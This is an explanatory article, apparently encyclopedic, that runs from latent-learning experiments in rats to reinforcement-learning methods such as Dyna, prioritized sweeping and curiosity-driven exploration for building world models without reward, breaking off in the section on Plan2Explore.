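# Reward-free pretraining in reinforcement learning and rapid adaptation once reward appears

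## Latent learning in rats and the same design in machines

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a number called reward. Normally the reward is available from the first step. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first spends a period in its environment with no task reward, meaning no reward from the environment or the designer for doing any particular task, and gets a task only afterwards. An agent that used the first period well then learns the task faster than one that starts from nothing. Psychologists saw this pattern in rats in the 1920s. They called it latent learning, meaning learning that happens without reward and shows in behaviour only when a reward makes it useful.

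### Rats in an unrewarded maze

H. C. Blodgett, who worked with the psychologist Edward Tolman at Berkeley, published the first important experiment in 1929. He ran hungry rats through a maze of six T-shaped units, each with one arm that led onward and one that was a blind alley. Some rats found food at the end of the maze from the first day, while others found the food box empty. According to Croake's critical review of the field, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (1973), the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Then Blodgett put food in their box, and almost at once they made nearly as few errors as the rats that had been fed there all along.

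Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with fourteen T units, gates that stopped a rat from turning back, and one run a day for 22 days. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found none until day 11. Because the third group discovered the food only at the end of that day's run, their errors on day 11 still belong to the unrewarded period, and day 12 was the first run the food could affect. On day 12 they did as well as the rats fed every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data. Ormrod (2007), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that the late-fed group went on to do slightly better than the always-fed one, and that both groups without food had already improved somewhat before any food appeared. This early improvement became the centre of the later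 dispute.

Most learning theorists of the day would not have predicted this result. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that satisfying rewards are necessary to strengthen habits, and Clark Hull later said much the same of rewards that reduce a need. On this view, a rat in a maze learns connections between what it senses and what it does, like a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing ones (a comparison that appears in the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). A late-fed rat on day 12 has eaten in the maze only once, so it should perform like an always-fed rat on day 2 and then improve just as slowly. Instead, it skipped the slow decline in errors. It is hard to see how one meal could have taught the rat fourteen correct turns unless it had already learned most of them.

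Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten unrewarded days but had no reason to use it. In his view, reward governed performance, while learning went on without it. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), he called the latent-learning studies that Blodgett began the original crucial experiments for his cognitive view of learning. He accepted motivation as a factor but rejected the idea that a pleasantness arriving after the act, "as from a squirt gun", somehow strengthens whichever connections the animal used last. His opponents were not persuaded. In *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) found that the problem of reinforcement was still hotly disputed almost forty years after Thorndike first stated the law.

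### Was the unrewarded phase really unrewarded?

"No reward" in these experiments meant no food, but the rats may have been rewarded in another way. Every run ended with the experimenter lifting the rat out of the end box. If rats dislike the maze, being removed from it is a reward, and it came in the same place each day. *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on episodic memory, still explains the never-fed group's behavior by treating exit from the maze as a small reward. Croake makes a similar complaint about a 1950 experiment by Spence, Bergmann and Lippitt, in which the end box was always the last thing the rat saw before it left the maze.

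Another possible source of reinforcement is escape from blind alleys. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl built a copy of Blodgett's six-unit maze and let rats explore it for two days after 28 hours without food, with nothing to eat or drink inside. The rats still came to avoid the blind alleys, and MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that getting out of one was reinforcing in itself. The effect can appear within as little as fifteen minutes, according to Jensen's 1957 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*.

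A small bias of this kind is enough to produce a sudden drop in errors, given Hull's way of combining terms. He took the tendency to make a response to be a product of habit strength and motivation. Write H₁ for the habit strength of the correct turn, H₂ for that of the wrong turn, and D for the motivation that multiplies both. The advantage of the correct turn is then

D × (H₁ − H₂).

During the days without food, H₁ is only slightly above H₂ and D is low, so the rat still errs often. When the rat finds food in the end box, the sights and smells of the maze become attached to a food drive, and D rises. In an invented example, habit strengths of 0.30 and 0.25 give an advantage of 0.05 when D is 1 and 0.20 when D is 4. Errors therefore fall abruptly although the habits have hardly changed. As Jensen points out, this explanation requires the rats to have favoured the correct turns slightly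 before the food came, and they had. The steep curve on day 12 therefore does not by itself rule out this explanation.

Jensen also points out that the design allows no proper control group. When a late-fed rat and an always-fed rat have had the same number of rewards, they differ in how well they know the maze, how hungry they are and how much they have been handled. After the same number of runs, as on day 12, they are equally familiar with the maze but differ in feeding history. Two attempts to repeat Blodgett's result also failed, one by Reynolds in 1945 and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale. Croake gives two plausible but post hoc explanations, that dry food was used where Blodgett had used wet mash and that Reynolds's rats had run other mazes before.

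Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the latent learning literature in 1951 and sorted the experiments into four designs. The counts below cover the studies Croake lists on each side.

| Design | What happens before the test | Effect found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (Blodgett) | Hungry rats run through the maze with no food at the end | 6 | 2 |
| Type II (free exploration) | Rats wander or live in the empty maze | 9 | 2 |
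| Type III | Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty run in a maze with food or water in it | 6 | 2 |
| Type IV | Hungry or thirsty rats run in a maze that holds something they do not currently need | 6 | 11 |

Such counts are crude because they treat experiments of very different quality alike. Croake's nine successes even include a 1946 study by Karn and Porter whose differences, by his own description, were not statistically significant. But the free-exploration studies do deserve the most weight, because they deal with the removal problem directly. In 1931, Haney gave rats 72 hours in an empty maze over four nights and fed them in their home cages by day, while a control group spent the nights in a rectangular passage with no blind alleys. Once food was in the maze, the explorers began with half as many errors as the controls and continued to make fewer errors throughout the 18 days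 of testing. In 1940, Buxton put rats into a twelve-unit maze and took them out at varying points, so that no single place could become the exit. After three nights he made them hungry, let them take a few bites in the food box, and moved them to the start. They found their way back to the food better than chance.

Rats that explore freely still encounter the blind alleys, though, and Jensen's thesis examines whether this explains the benefit of exploration. His first study, with 21 rats, used the usual design and found that six hours of exploration helped. In a second study, also with 21, he let the explorers see only the correct path, not the blind alleys, and the benefit vanished. In a third, with 50 rats, he removed the blocks so that the maze had choice points but no dead ends, and again exploration did not help. He concluded that rats tire of the dead ends and avoid them, which requires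 no map. This is a serious alternative explanation, but not a decisive one. He calls the design of the second study unclear, and in a maze with many good routes, like the one in the third, knowing the layout may not improve performance much.

An experiment by John Seward in 1949 avoids both objections. He used a single T-maze with a different box at each end, so neither arm was a blind alley. Rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, they had three more minutes in the maze and then a wait of about 25 minutes. Seward then placed each rat directly in one of the two boxes, where it found food for the first time, and afterwards set it down at the start. Most of the explorers went to the correct side, while rats treated the same way but without the exploration chose at chance. Nothing during exploration favoured the side where food later appeared, so a habit formed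 earlier cannot explain the choice. The rat had to connect the box where it had just eaten with a turn it had made on earlier days. This knowledge was fragile, since the rats fell back to chance when Seward removed either the cues inside the maze or those in the room, but the experiment is still better evidence for latent learning than the famous curve.

Latent learning is evidence that the rats knew what leads to what. There is weaker evidence that they had anything like a map, with distances and directions. In Tolman's best-known test for a map, in 1946, he and two colleagues blocked a familiar route and found that many rats chose an alley pointing towards the food. But a January 2026 meta-analysis of such experiments, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reported poor replicability and little evidence that rats take the shortcut. The comparison with machines requires only that the rats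 knew what leads to what, not that they had a map.

### Stored values and stored models

Reinforcement learning describes the rat's problem with a handful of terms. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a particular junction of the maze. In each state the agent picks an action, say left or right, and the environment responds with a next state and a reward, which may be zero. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Since a reward soon is usually worth more than the same reward later, each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent can expect from it under a given policy. It is often handier to attach this number to a state and an action together:

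Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on. If γ is 0.9 and a single reward of 1 arrives on the fourteenth step from now, the present value is 0.9 to the power 13, or about 0.25.

An agent can arrive at good actions in two quite different ways. A model-free agent keeps only the values (or only the policy) and corrects them from experience. A common rule, called Q-learning, changes the stored number after each step:

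Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here s′ is the state the agent just reached, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α sets how far each step moves the stored value. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by what just happened. A model-based agent instead stores what follows each action and calculates the values from that. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, write that model-free learning tends to end in good policies but needs a lot of data, while model-based learning needs less data but more computation, and performs worse when errors in the model accumulate.

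Suppose both agents spend ten days in the maze without food. Every reward is zero, and if the model-free agent starts with every Q at zero, so is every value it looks ahead to. The bracket is therefore 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0, and the agent's table never changes, however often it runs the maze. If the designer starts the values above zero, they fall towards zero, fastest where the agent goes most. This leaves a rough trace of where the agent has been, but no record of which turn leads where. The simplest methods that adjust the policy directly have the same problem, because they scale each adjustment by the reward that followed.

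The first reward doesn't help this agent much either, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats improved after finding food once. Suppose a maze has fourteen correct turns in a row and the agent updates each value once, as it passes. The first rewarded run changes only the value of the last turn. The second run also changes the value of the turn before it, because that update uses the value of the turn that follows. The first turn gets a value above zero only on the fourteenth rewarded run. Variants that pass credit back along the whole path at once shorten the wait, but after a single run they credit whatever the agent did on that run, including detours.

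The model-based agent is in a different position. Its store is a list of entries such as "left at junction 5 leads to junction 6", and an unrewarded run fills in those entries exactly as well as a rewarded one. When food turns up, one fact changes, namely the reward for reaching the end box. The agent can then apply

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

over and over to its own stored entries, reading r and s′ from the list, until the numbers settle. It has a complete set of values before it takes another step. This is the drop on day 12 in its purest form, and it requires no geometry, only a record of what leads to what.

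### The two-phase design

The machine version of Blodgett's experiment has an unrewarded phase, then a reward, then a test. Menezes and colleagues built one that follows the rat studies closely. Their agents moved through a simulated open field of 10 by 10 squares or a copy of Tolman's fourteen-unit maze. One agent had 50 trials with a reward of zero at the goal, then 50 with a reward of 5. The comparison agent had no earlier exposure and received the reward from its first trial. The first agent stored a successor representation, a table of how often it could expect to visit each state from each starting point, held here in neural networks. Averaged over 30 simulations, the agent with earlier exposure showed no discernible progress during the unrewarded trials. Once rewarded, it reached the goal sooner and more consistently than the comparison agent did after the same number of rewarded trials.

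Experiments with machines avoid some of the doubts about the rat experiments. The designer can set the reward to exactly zero and check that it was zero. The agent feels neither hunger nor relief at leaving the maze, and a control agent can be identical in everything except its history. But at any given rewarded trial, the agent with earlier exposure in this study had completed 50 more trials than the agent without it. Its lead therefore shows that unrewarded experience helps, but not that it helps as much as rewarded experience. The comparison between rats on day 12 met that stricter standard because both groups had run the maze eleven times.

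The timing of the test also matters, because a first-trial score means different things depending on how the agent learns of the reward. Adaptation is zero-shot if the designer tells the agent what the new reward is and the agent performs the task with no further interaction with the environment, and few-shot if the agent needs a small, stated amount of further interaction. Blodgett's rats learned of the food only by reaching it, and the agents of Menezes and colleagues likewise had to come across their reward. Later trials show whether a pretrained agent keeps an early lead or an agent without pretraining soon catches up.

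### Three ways to depend on reward

"The agent learned without reward" can be true in one respect and false in another. Three separate questions decide how far it is true.

Stored knowledge can range from a list of what leads to what, which contains no reward information, to a table of values, which contains little else. Many modern agents fall between the two. They learn a world model, which predicts what follows each action, and in some of them the same network also learns to predict reward, so reward influences which features of the world the model keeps.

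Experience recorded without rewards can still have been shaped by a reward that influenced where the agent went. The simulation by Menezes and colleagues is a mild case. Its unrewarded trials ended when the agent reached the future goal, and the agent then rehearsed extra steps from the goal to itself, to imitate a rat's stay in the goal box. The procedure therefore singled out the goal location even though the reward was zero. Blodgett's procedure did the same, and later rat studies that varied the unrewarded phase found that such details change how much it helps. Many agents also receive an intrinsic reward, for surprise or novelty, for instance, which affects what they see even when there is no task.

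Knowledge gained without reward is of limited use if training on the first task destroys it. This can happen in neural networks because fine-tuning, which is continued training on a task reward, changes the same weights that hold what the agent learned before. An experiment with rats hints at a similar problem. In 1940, according to Croake, Spence and Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-shaped maze with food at one end and water at the other. When the rats were then made hungry or thirsty, they chose the correct side. The next day the experimenters switched the need, and the rats failed to change sides. Meehl and MacCorquodale later got rats to make the switch in a maze whose two arms were easier to tell apart. So the first rats may have lost what they knew about the other arm, or they may have kept it and followed a new habit instead. It is hard to tell which happened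 in a rat, but researchers can directly inspect what an artificial agent has stored.

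## Dyna: spreading a new reward through a stored model

An agent that has stored a model of its environment can recompute all its values when a reward appears. This is quick in a maze with fourteen turns, but in a large environment it may take longer than the agent can wait, and the agent must repeat it whenever the environment changes. In 1990 Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, proposed Dyna, which spreads the computation over time. The agent updates its values after each real step, then updates them again on some steps that it simulates with a learned model. It can stop simulating at any point and act on its current values. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, stresses that no planning comes between perception and action, because the agent just looks up the action with the highest value and takes it.

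### The loop

Sutton described two versions. Dyna-AHC keeps a policy and a table of state values side by side, while Dyna-Q keeps only the action values Q(s, a) and corrects them by Q-learning. Dyna-Q is simpler and fits in a few lines:

```
repeat:
    s ← current state
    a ← action with the highest Q(s, a), or now and then a random one
    take action a; observe reward r and next state s′
    Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
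    Model(s, a) ← (r, s′)
    repeat k times:
        choose a state x and an action b already tried there
        (r, x′) ← Model(x, b)
        Q(x, b) ← Q(x, b) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, b′) − Q(x, b) ]
```

At each step, the agent acts, updates one value, records the transition in a table that serves as its model, and then applies the same update to k recorded transitions. The updates differ only in whether the reward and next state come from the environment or from the table. If k is zero, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. This version of the model keeps only the latest outcome of each action in each state, which is enough if that outcome is always the same. If outcomes vary, the agent has to store how often each one occurs.

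While there is no reward, neither the real nor the simulated updates change anything, so the agent learns only through the line that fills in the model.

### Four states in a row

Consider a corridor of four states, s1 to s4, where the only action is to go on. In s4, going on means eating, which pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, all values start at zero, and the learning rate is 1, so that each update simply replaces the old value. An agent that updates its values only as it walks needs four walks before s1 has any value:

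| After walk | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Now suppose a Dyna agent has already walked the corridor once while it was empty. Its values are still zero, but its model has four entries: s1 leads to s2, s2 to s3, s3 to s4, and s4 to the end, each with a reward of 0. On its next visit to s4 it finds the food. The real step sets the value of s4 to 1 and changes the reward in the last entry from 0 to 1. Three simulated updates in backward order then do the rest:

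- s3: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- s2: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- s1: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

These are the values that the other agent had after four walks.

The example exaggerates the benefit of the empty walk. A Dyna agent that skipped it would record the same transitions on its first rewarded walk and could then run the same three updates. The empty walk matters when the agent reaches the food without passing through the states it will need later. If an experimenter places the agent in s4, as Seward placed his rats in the food box, only an agent that already knows the corridor can pass the value back to s1. Earlier exploration also matters in a maze with branches, where the first route to the food may be a poor one and a better route may lie among turns the agent made earlier.

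### What the reward changes

The corridor agent stores P(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state; R(s, a), the immediate reward; and V(s), the long-run value, which it computes in advance and caches (stores for later lookup). This notation comes from *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017). When the food appeared, one entry of R changed and then all four cached values changed, but P stayed the same.

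Sutton's table keeps the reward and the next state in one entry, but nothing forces the agent to learn them together. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the two estimates separate rules:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + α [ r − R(s, a) ]

P(·|s, a) ← P(·|s, a) + α [ ⟨s′⟩ − P(·|s, a) ]

Here ⟨s′⟩ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent reached and a 0 for every other state. The reward r appears only in the upper rule, so a lack of reward affects the transition model only if it changes where the agent goes.

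Russek and colleagues use the same division to sort Tolman's experiments. In latent learning, the experimenter changes R by putting food where there was none, while in a detour experiment, the experimenter changes P by blocking a passage. An agent with a one-step model can adapt to either change once it has encountered the change in one place. An agent with only cached values has to walk from the start to the changed place again, however good its values were before.

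This holds only if the model predicts single steps. Wan and colleagues also built an agent whose model predicted the state and the accumulated reward two steps ahead, given the current state and one action. The outcome also depends on the second action, which the agent chose using its policy at the time, so the model's predictions reflected the policy learned for the old task. This agent failed to adapt to a new reward.

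### Sutton's first maze

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the scheme on a 6-by-9 grid with barriers. The agent earned a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step, and it returned to the start each time it reached the goal. Sutton compared Dyna-AHC agents that made 0, 10 or 100 simulated updates for each real step, averaging 100 runs of each. All of them shortened their paths dramatically, but those that made simulated updates did so much faster. With 100 simulated updates per step, the agent had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip.

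The agents already differed halfway through the second trip. The agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, since each trip added one more step to its policy. The agent with 100 simulated updates had also learned only that step on its first trip, but while wandering on the second, it built a policy that would reach almost back to the start by the end of the trip.

This is good evidence that simulated steps can replace real ones. It doesn't test latent learning, because the agents received a reward at the goal from the first trip and learned the model and the values at the same time.

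### Too few updates, or updates in the wrong places

The corridor example made its three backward updates in a convenient order, but the plain loop picks entries at random. Each update then has a one in four chance of picking the next useful entry, so the value takes twelve simulated updates on average to reach s1. This number grows quickly with the size of the maze. With fourteen junctions and two turns at each, the table has 28 entries. Once the last turn has its value, thirteen more have to receive theirs in the right order, which takes 13 × 28 = 364 random updates on average, again with a learning rate of 1. At ten simulated updates per real step, the agent takes about 36 more steps before the first junction has any value.

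An agent that gets little time to simulate therefore behaves much like one without a model. Russek and colleagues note that Dyna, as a theory of the brain, falls back to ordinary Q-learning when there is too little time for replay or the situation is truly novel. Tolman and Honzik's rats made one run a day, so they had ample time for replay between the first meal and the next run. The sudden drop in errors on day 12 therefore cannot show whether rats plan at the choice point or update stored values beforehand.

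Updating in a better order saves most of this work. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) uses the agent's past experience to decide which updates matter most. The agent keeps a queue of state–action pairs, ranked by how much an update would change their values. It updates the top pair, then looks up which pairs lead into that pair's state. Any whose value would now change by more than a small threshold join the queue. In the corridor, the food changes the value of s4, which puts s3 at the top of the queue, then s2, then s1. The agent therefore works backward from the goal without being told where it is.

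Prioritized sweeping suits reward-free pretraining particularly well. During the unrewarded phase no update would change any value, so the queue stays empty and the agent runs no simulated updates. When a reward appears, updates start where it was found and spread outwards. This requires the agent to find the states that lead into a given state, which is easy with a table and much harder with a neural network that only predicts forwards.

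Wan and colleagues show how much the choice of updates can matter when the reward changes. They trained agents in a grid with two end states, T1 and T2, where T1 gave a reward of 4 and T2 gave 2. Then they cut the reward at T1 to 1 and let the agents train only in a small zone around T1, which they could not leave without ending the episode. Since the agents could not revisit the rest of the grid, they had to use what they had stored to turn towards T2 almost everywhere if they were to do well from other starting points.

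One agent, which had a one-step model and updated a randomly chosen state at each step, switched to T2. Another had the same model but updated only the state it was in. It failed because what it learned about T1 never spread to states outside the zone. Before the change, these two agents and the one with the two-step model had all done about equally well, so how fast an agent learns a single task is a poor guide to how well it can reuse its model. The two failing agents did worse than a model-free one. They mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while the model-free agent kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

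The same group ran a similar test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn neural-network models from images, using a simulated two-jointed arm and two targets. Both adapted poorly. A modified Dyna with linear functions instead of tables did adapt, but Wan and colleagues could not get a nonlinear version to work. The agent gets no signal that the task has changed, and it has to give up its old reward estimate around T1 without losing what it knows about the places it can't revisit. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a memory of past experience that forgets only locally. The 2022 tests show that having a world model doesn't guarantee quick adaptation, but they predate the later Dreamer versions and leave open how well current agents would do.

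### Wrong models and the exploration bonus

If the environment changes, the agent keeps planning with an outdated model. Sutton tested Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ on two such changes, with each agent making ten simulated updates per real step. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time.

In the blocking maze, a short path led to the goal for the first 1,000 steps. Sutton then closed it, opened a longer one, and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps, averaging the results over 50 runs. Dyna-AHC earned almost no reward after the change, while both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. A model that still shows the closed path as open tends to get corrected, because the agent follows it into the barrier. The agent then records that the move is blocked, and further simulated updates lower the values that led it there.

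In the harder shortcut maze, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path before Sutton opened a shorter one and left the long one open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other agents' models did not include it, and because the long path still worked, nothing they encountered contradicted those models. More planning with the same models would only have confirmed the long path.

Dyna-Q+ counts the number of time steps n since it last took each action in each state, and adds a bonus to the reward when it updates:

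Q(x, b) ← Q(x, b) + α [ r + κ√n + γ max Q(x′, b′) − Q(x, b) ]

The small constant κ sets the strength of the bonus. If κ is 0.01, an action last tried 100 steps ago gets a bonus of 0.1, and one last tried 10,000 steps ago gets 1, as much as the goal. Because the bonus is included in the simulated updates, it spreads back through the model just as the value of food does. The agent can therefore plan a long trip to a neglected corner, which occasional random moves would rarely reach.

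The bonus also encourages the agent to try actions it has never taken. The plain loop has no entries for these actions, so value can't pass through them. If the corridor agent had never walked from s2 to s3, food in s4 would raise the values of s4 and s3 but not those of earlier states. Sutton gave Dyna-Q+ a placeholder for every untried action, which assumes that the action yields no reward and leaves the agent where it is. This guess is usually wrong, but it gives the bonus an entry to attach to, so the agent tries the action. Sutton admits that his mazes were small enough for an agent to explore every state, which is seldom true elsewhere.

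Dyna-Q+ also learned the original paths faster than plain Dyna-Q. But it kept checking things that had not changed, and in the shortcut maze it earned reward at a slightly lower rate during the first 3,000 steps. Sutton concluded that it would eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q in an environment that never changes. The bonus is also an early example of intrinsic reward, and it works even when there is no task reward. It affects which transitions the agent records, and it makes the cached values a mixture of task reward and curiosity, though the recorded transitions contain neither.

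How much does a wrong model cost? Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound for agents whose states are points in a continuous space and whose environment is deterministic. Let e_r be the largest error in the predicted reward for one step and e_d the largest error in the predicted next state. For a given policy, the gap between the discounted return in the model and in reality is at most

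e_r / (1 − γ) + e_d × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ].

The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much a small change in input can change the next state, the reward and the chosen action, respectively. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1. If γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1 and L_π = 0 (the policy takes the same action everywhere), the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the transition error by 90. The transition error has the larger multiplier because an error in the predicted state carries over into every later prediction.

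This is a worst-case bound. It held in all 525 configurations that Timor and colleagues tested, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. Still, it suggests that a mistake in the transition model, which reward-free pretraining is supposed to supply, can do more damage than a mistake of similar size in the reward estimate.

### Simulating in a compressed state

Recent agents such as Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 train in imagination, which means that their policies learn from trajectories generated by a learned world model. Timor and colleagues trace this approach back to Dyna. A table cannot feasibly hold an entry for every possible camera image, so these agents simulate in a latent state, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from what the agent observes. The survey *World Models* (2026) also notes that simulated steps supplement real ones in Dyna-Q,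 whereas Dreamer trains its value and policy networks entirely on imagined trajectories.

In principle, transitions and reward remain separate, since one learned model generates the trajectory and another scores it. Timor and colleagues observe that earlier work in this line treated the two as one coupled object, and they give each its own error and sample budget. Transitions are often easy to collect, while a reward sample may need a person to judge what the agent did. An agent can therefore gather most of its transitions before anyone has chosen a task.

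## Exploring without reward to build a world model

A world model predicts well only in situations similar to those the agent has already encountered. Before it has a task, the agent must decide where to go with no reward to guide it, and the simplest way is to act at random. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all standard algorithms then in practical use explored by some form of randomization.

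### Why random movement covers too little

In the worst case, as Jin and colleagues note, a random walk takes exponential time to reach distant parts of an environment. For example, an agent might have to pass through fourteen doors in a row, each with two handles, where the wrong handle sends it back to the first door. If it picks handles at random, it has a 1 in 16,384 chance of getting through on any one attempt, and each extra door halves that chance. If it instead remembers which handles worked and heads for the first door it hasn't solved, it needs at most fifteen attempts. Many environments have this structure to some degree.

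In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from. When the researchers added a second reward for transitions the agent predicted badly, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

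### Three families of intrinsic reward

That second reward is an intrinsic reward, a number the agent computes for itself. A reinforcement-learning algorithm works the same way wherever its reward comes from, so the methods that teach an agent to score points can also teach it to explore. Sutton's bonus for neglected actions in Dyna-Q+ was an intrinsic reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts 24 such rewards into three families (curiosity, entropy and competency), though some methods mix them.

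Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions. The version that Burda and colleagues studied is the squared prediction error:

r = ‖ f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1}) ‖²

Here x_t is what the agent observes at time t, a_t is its action, φ turns an observation into a list of features, and f is a network that learns to predict the next features. The error is large where the agent has little experience, and it shrinks as f learns. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. But even a φ with fixed random weights did well on many games.

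Without access to the score, curious agents of this kind scored higher than random ones in 70 to 75 percent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features. This result may not generalize well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games so that players who seek new things also make progress, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than a random one.

Entropy rewards ignore predictions and favour states the agent has rarely visited. With a small table of states, the classical bonus is

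r = 1/√n(s, a),

where n(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts it with a later bonus of 1/n(s, a), which fades faster: after 100 visits, the classical bonus is 0.1 and the later one 0.01. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so counting fails there, and agents instead estimate how densely past experience fills the neighbourhood of a new observation. Some use the distance to its nearest neighbours. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, fit a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to the agent's past states and reward it for entering regions it has seldom visited.

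Competency rewards favour behaviour with recognizable results. In a common form, the agent draws a skill number z at random, acts according to a policy that takes z as an input, and has a classifier q guess z from the state it reaches. The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier at chance gives a reward of 0, and a perfect one gives log 8, or about 2.1. The agent therefore learns eight kinds of behaviour that lead to distinguishable states. Nothing in the formula requires those states to be far apart, so eight slightly different poses could earn the full reward while most of the environment remained unexplored.

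### The noisy television

Prediction error is a good guide for exploration only if the agent can reduce it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and doesn't shrink. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a television showing static. No amount of watching makes the next frame predictable, so the error stays high and an agent rewarded for error keeps watching. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that a coin flip has the same effect.

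In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of the 900 cells show the agent 200 random bits, redrawn on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each bit, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the agent trains. In the other half, the observations are fixed and the error can fall to zero. An agent that maximizes prediction error therefore always has a reason to stay in the random half, where it can learn nothing.

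Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in their games, so they put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

One remedy is to choose features that leave out whatever the agent can't affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) uses the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which are unpredictable and irrelevant. Its features come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the leaves don't help with that inference. But these features don't exclude a television with a remote control, because pressing the button changes the picture. According to the short history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric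 Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another remedy in 1991, which is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then earns nothing for watching static, because its prediction error never falls.

### Why disagreement fades

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained several predictors on the same task, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data, and rewarded the agent for the variance among their predictions. This variance is high in unfamiliar places and falls as the predictors learn the same thing. It also falls where outcomes are random, because each predictor learns to predict the average outcome.

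Suppose a coin gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each predictor outputs the average of the n flips it has seen. Each predictor's expected squared error on the next flip is 0.25 + 0.25/n, while the expected variance between independent predictors is 0.25/n.

| Flips seen by each predictor | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 |

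The prediction error levels off at 0.25, the variance of the coin itself. Disagreement goes to zero.

Disagreement shrinks more slowly where outcomes are noisier. If the noise has variance σ², disagreement after n visits is about σ²/n, so with 100 times the variance, it takes 100 times as many visits to fall to the same level. A very noisy television can therefore still attract the agent for a long time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a worse problem with measures such as total predictive variance, which mix noise with ignorance whenever some states are noisier than others. Disagreement between average predictions avoids most of this problem because it excludes the noise that each predictor expects around its own average.

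Another advantage of disagreement is that an agent with a world model can calculate it for places it has not yet reached, because it depends only on the current state and a proposed action. The agent can calculate prediction error only after acting, since that requires the actual next observation.

### Plan2Explore

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that searches its world model for sequences of actions that should lead somewhere new. Earlier curious agents mostly measured novelty only after reaching a place, so they learned to return to places that had been new when they first got there.

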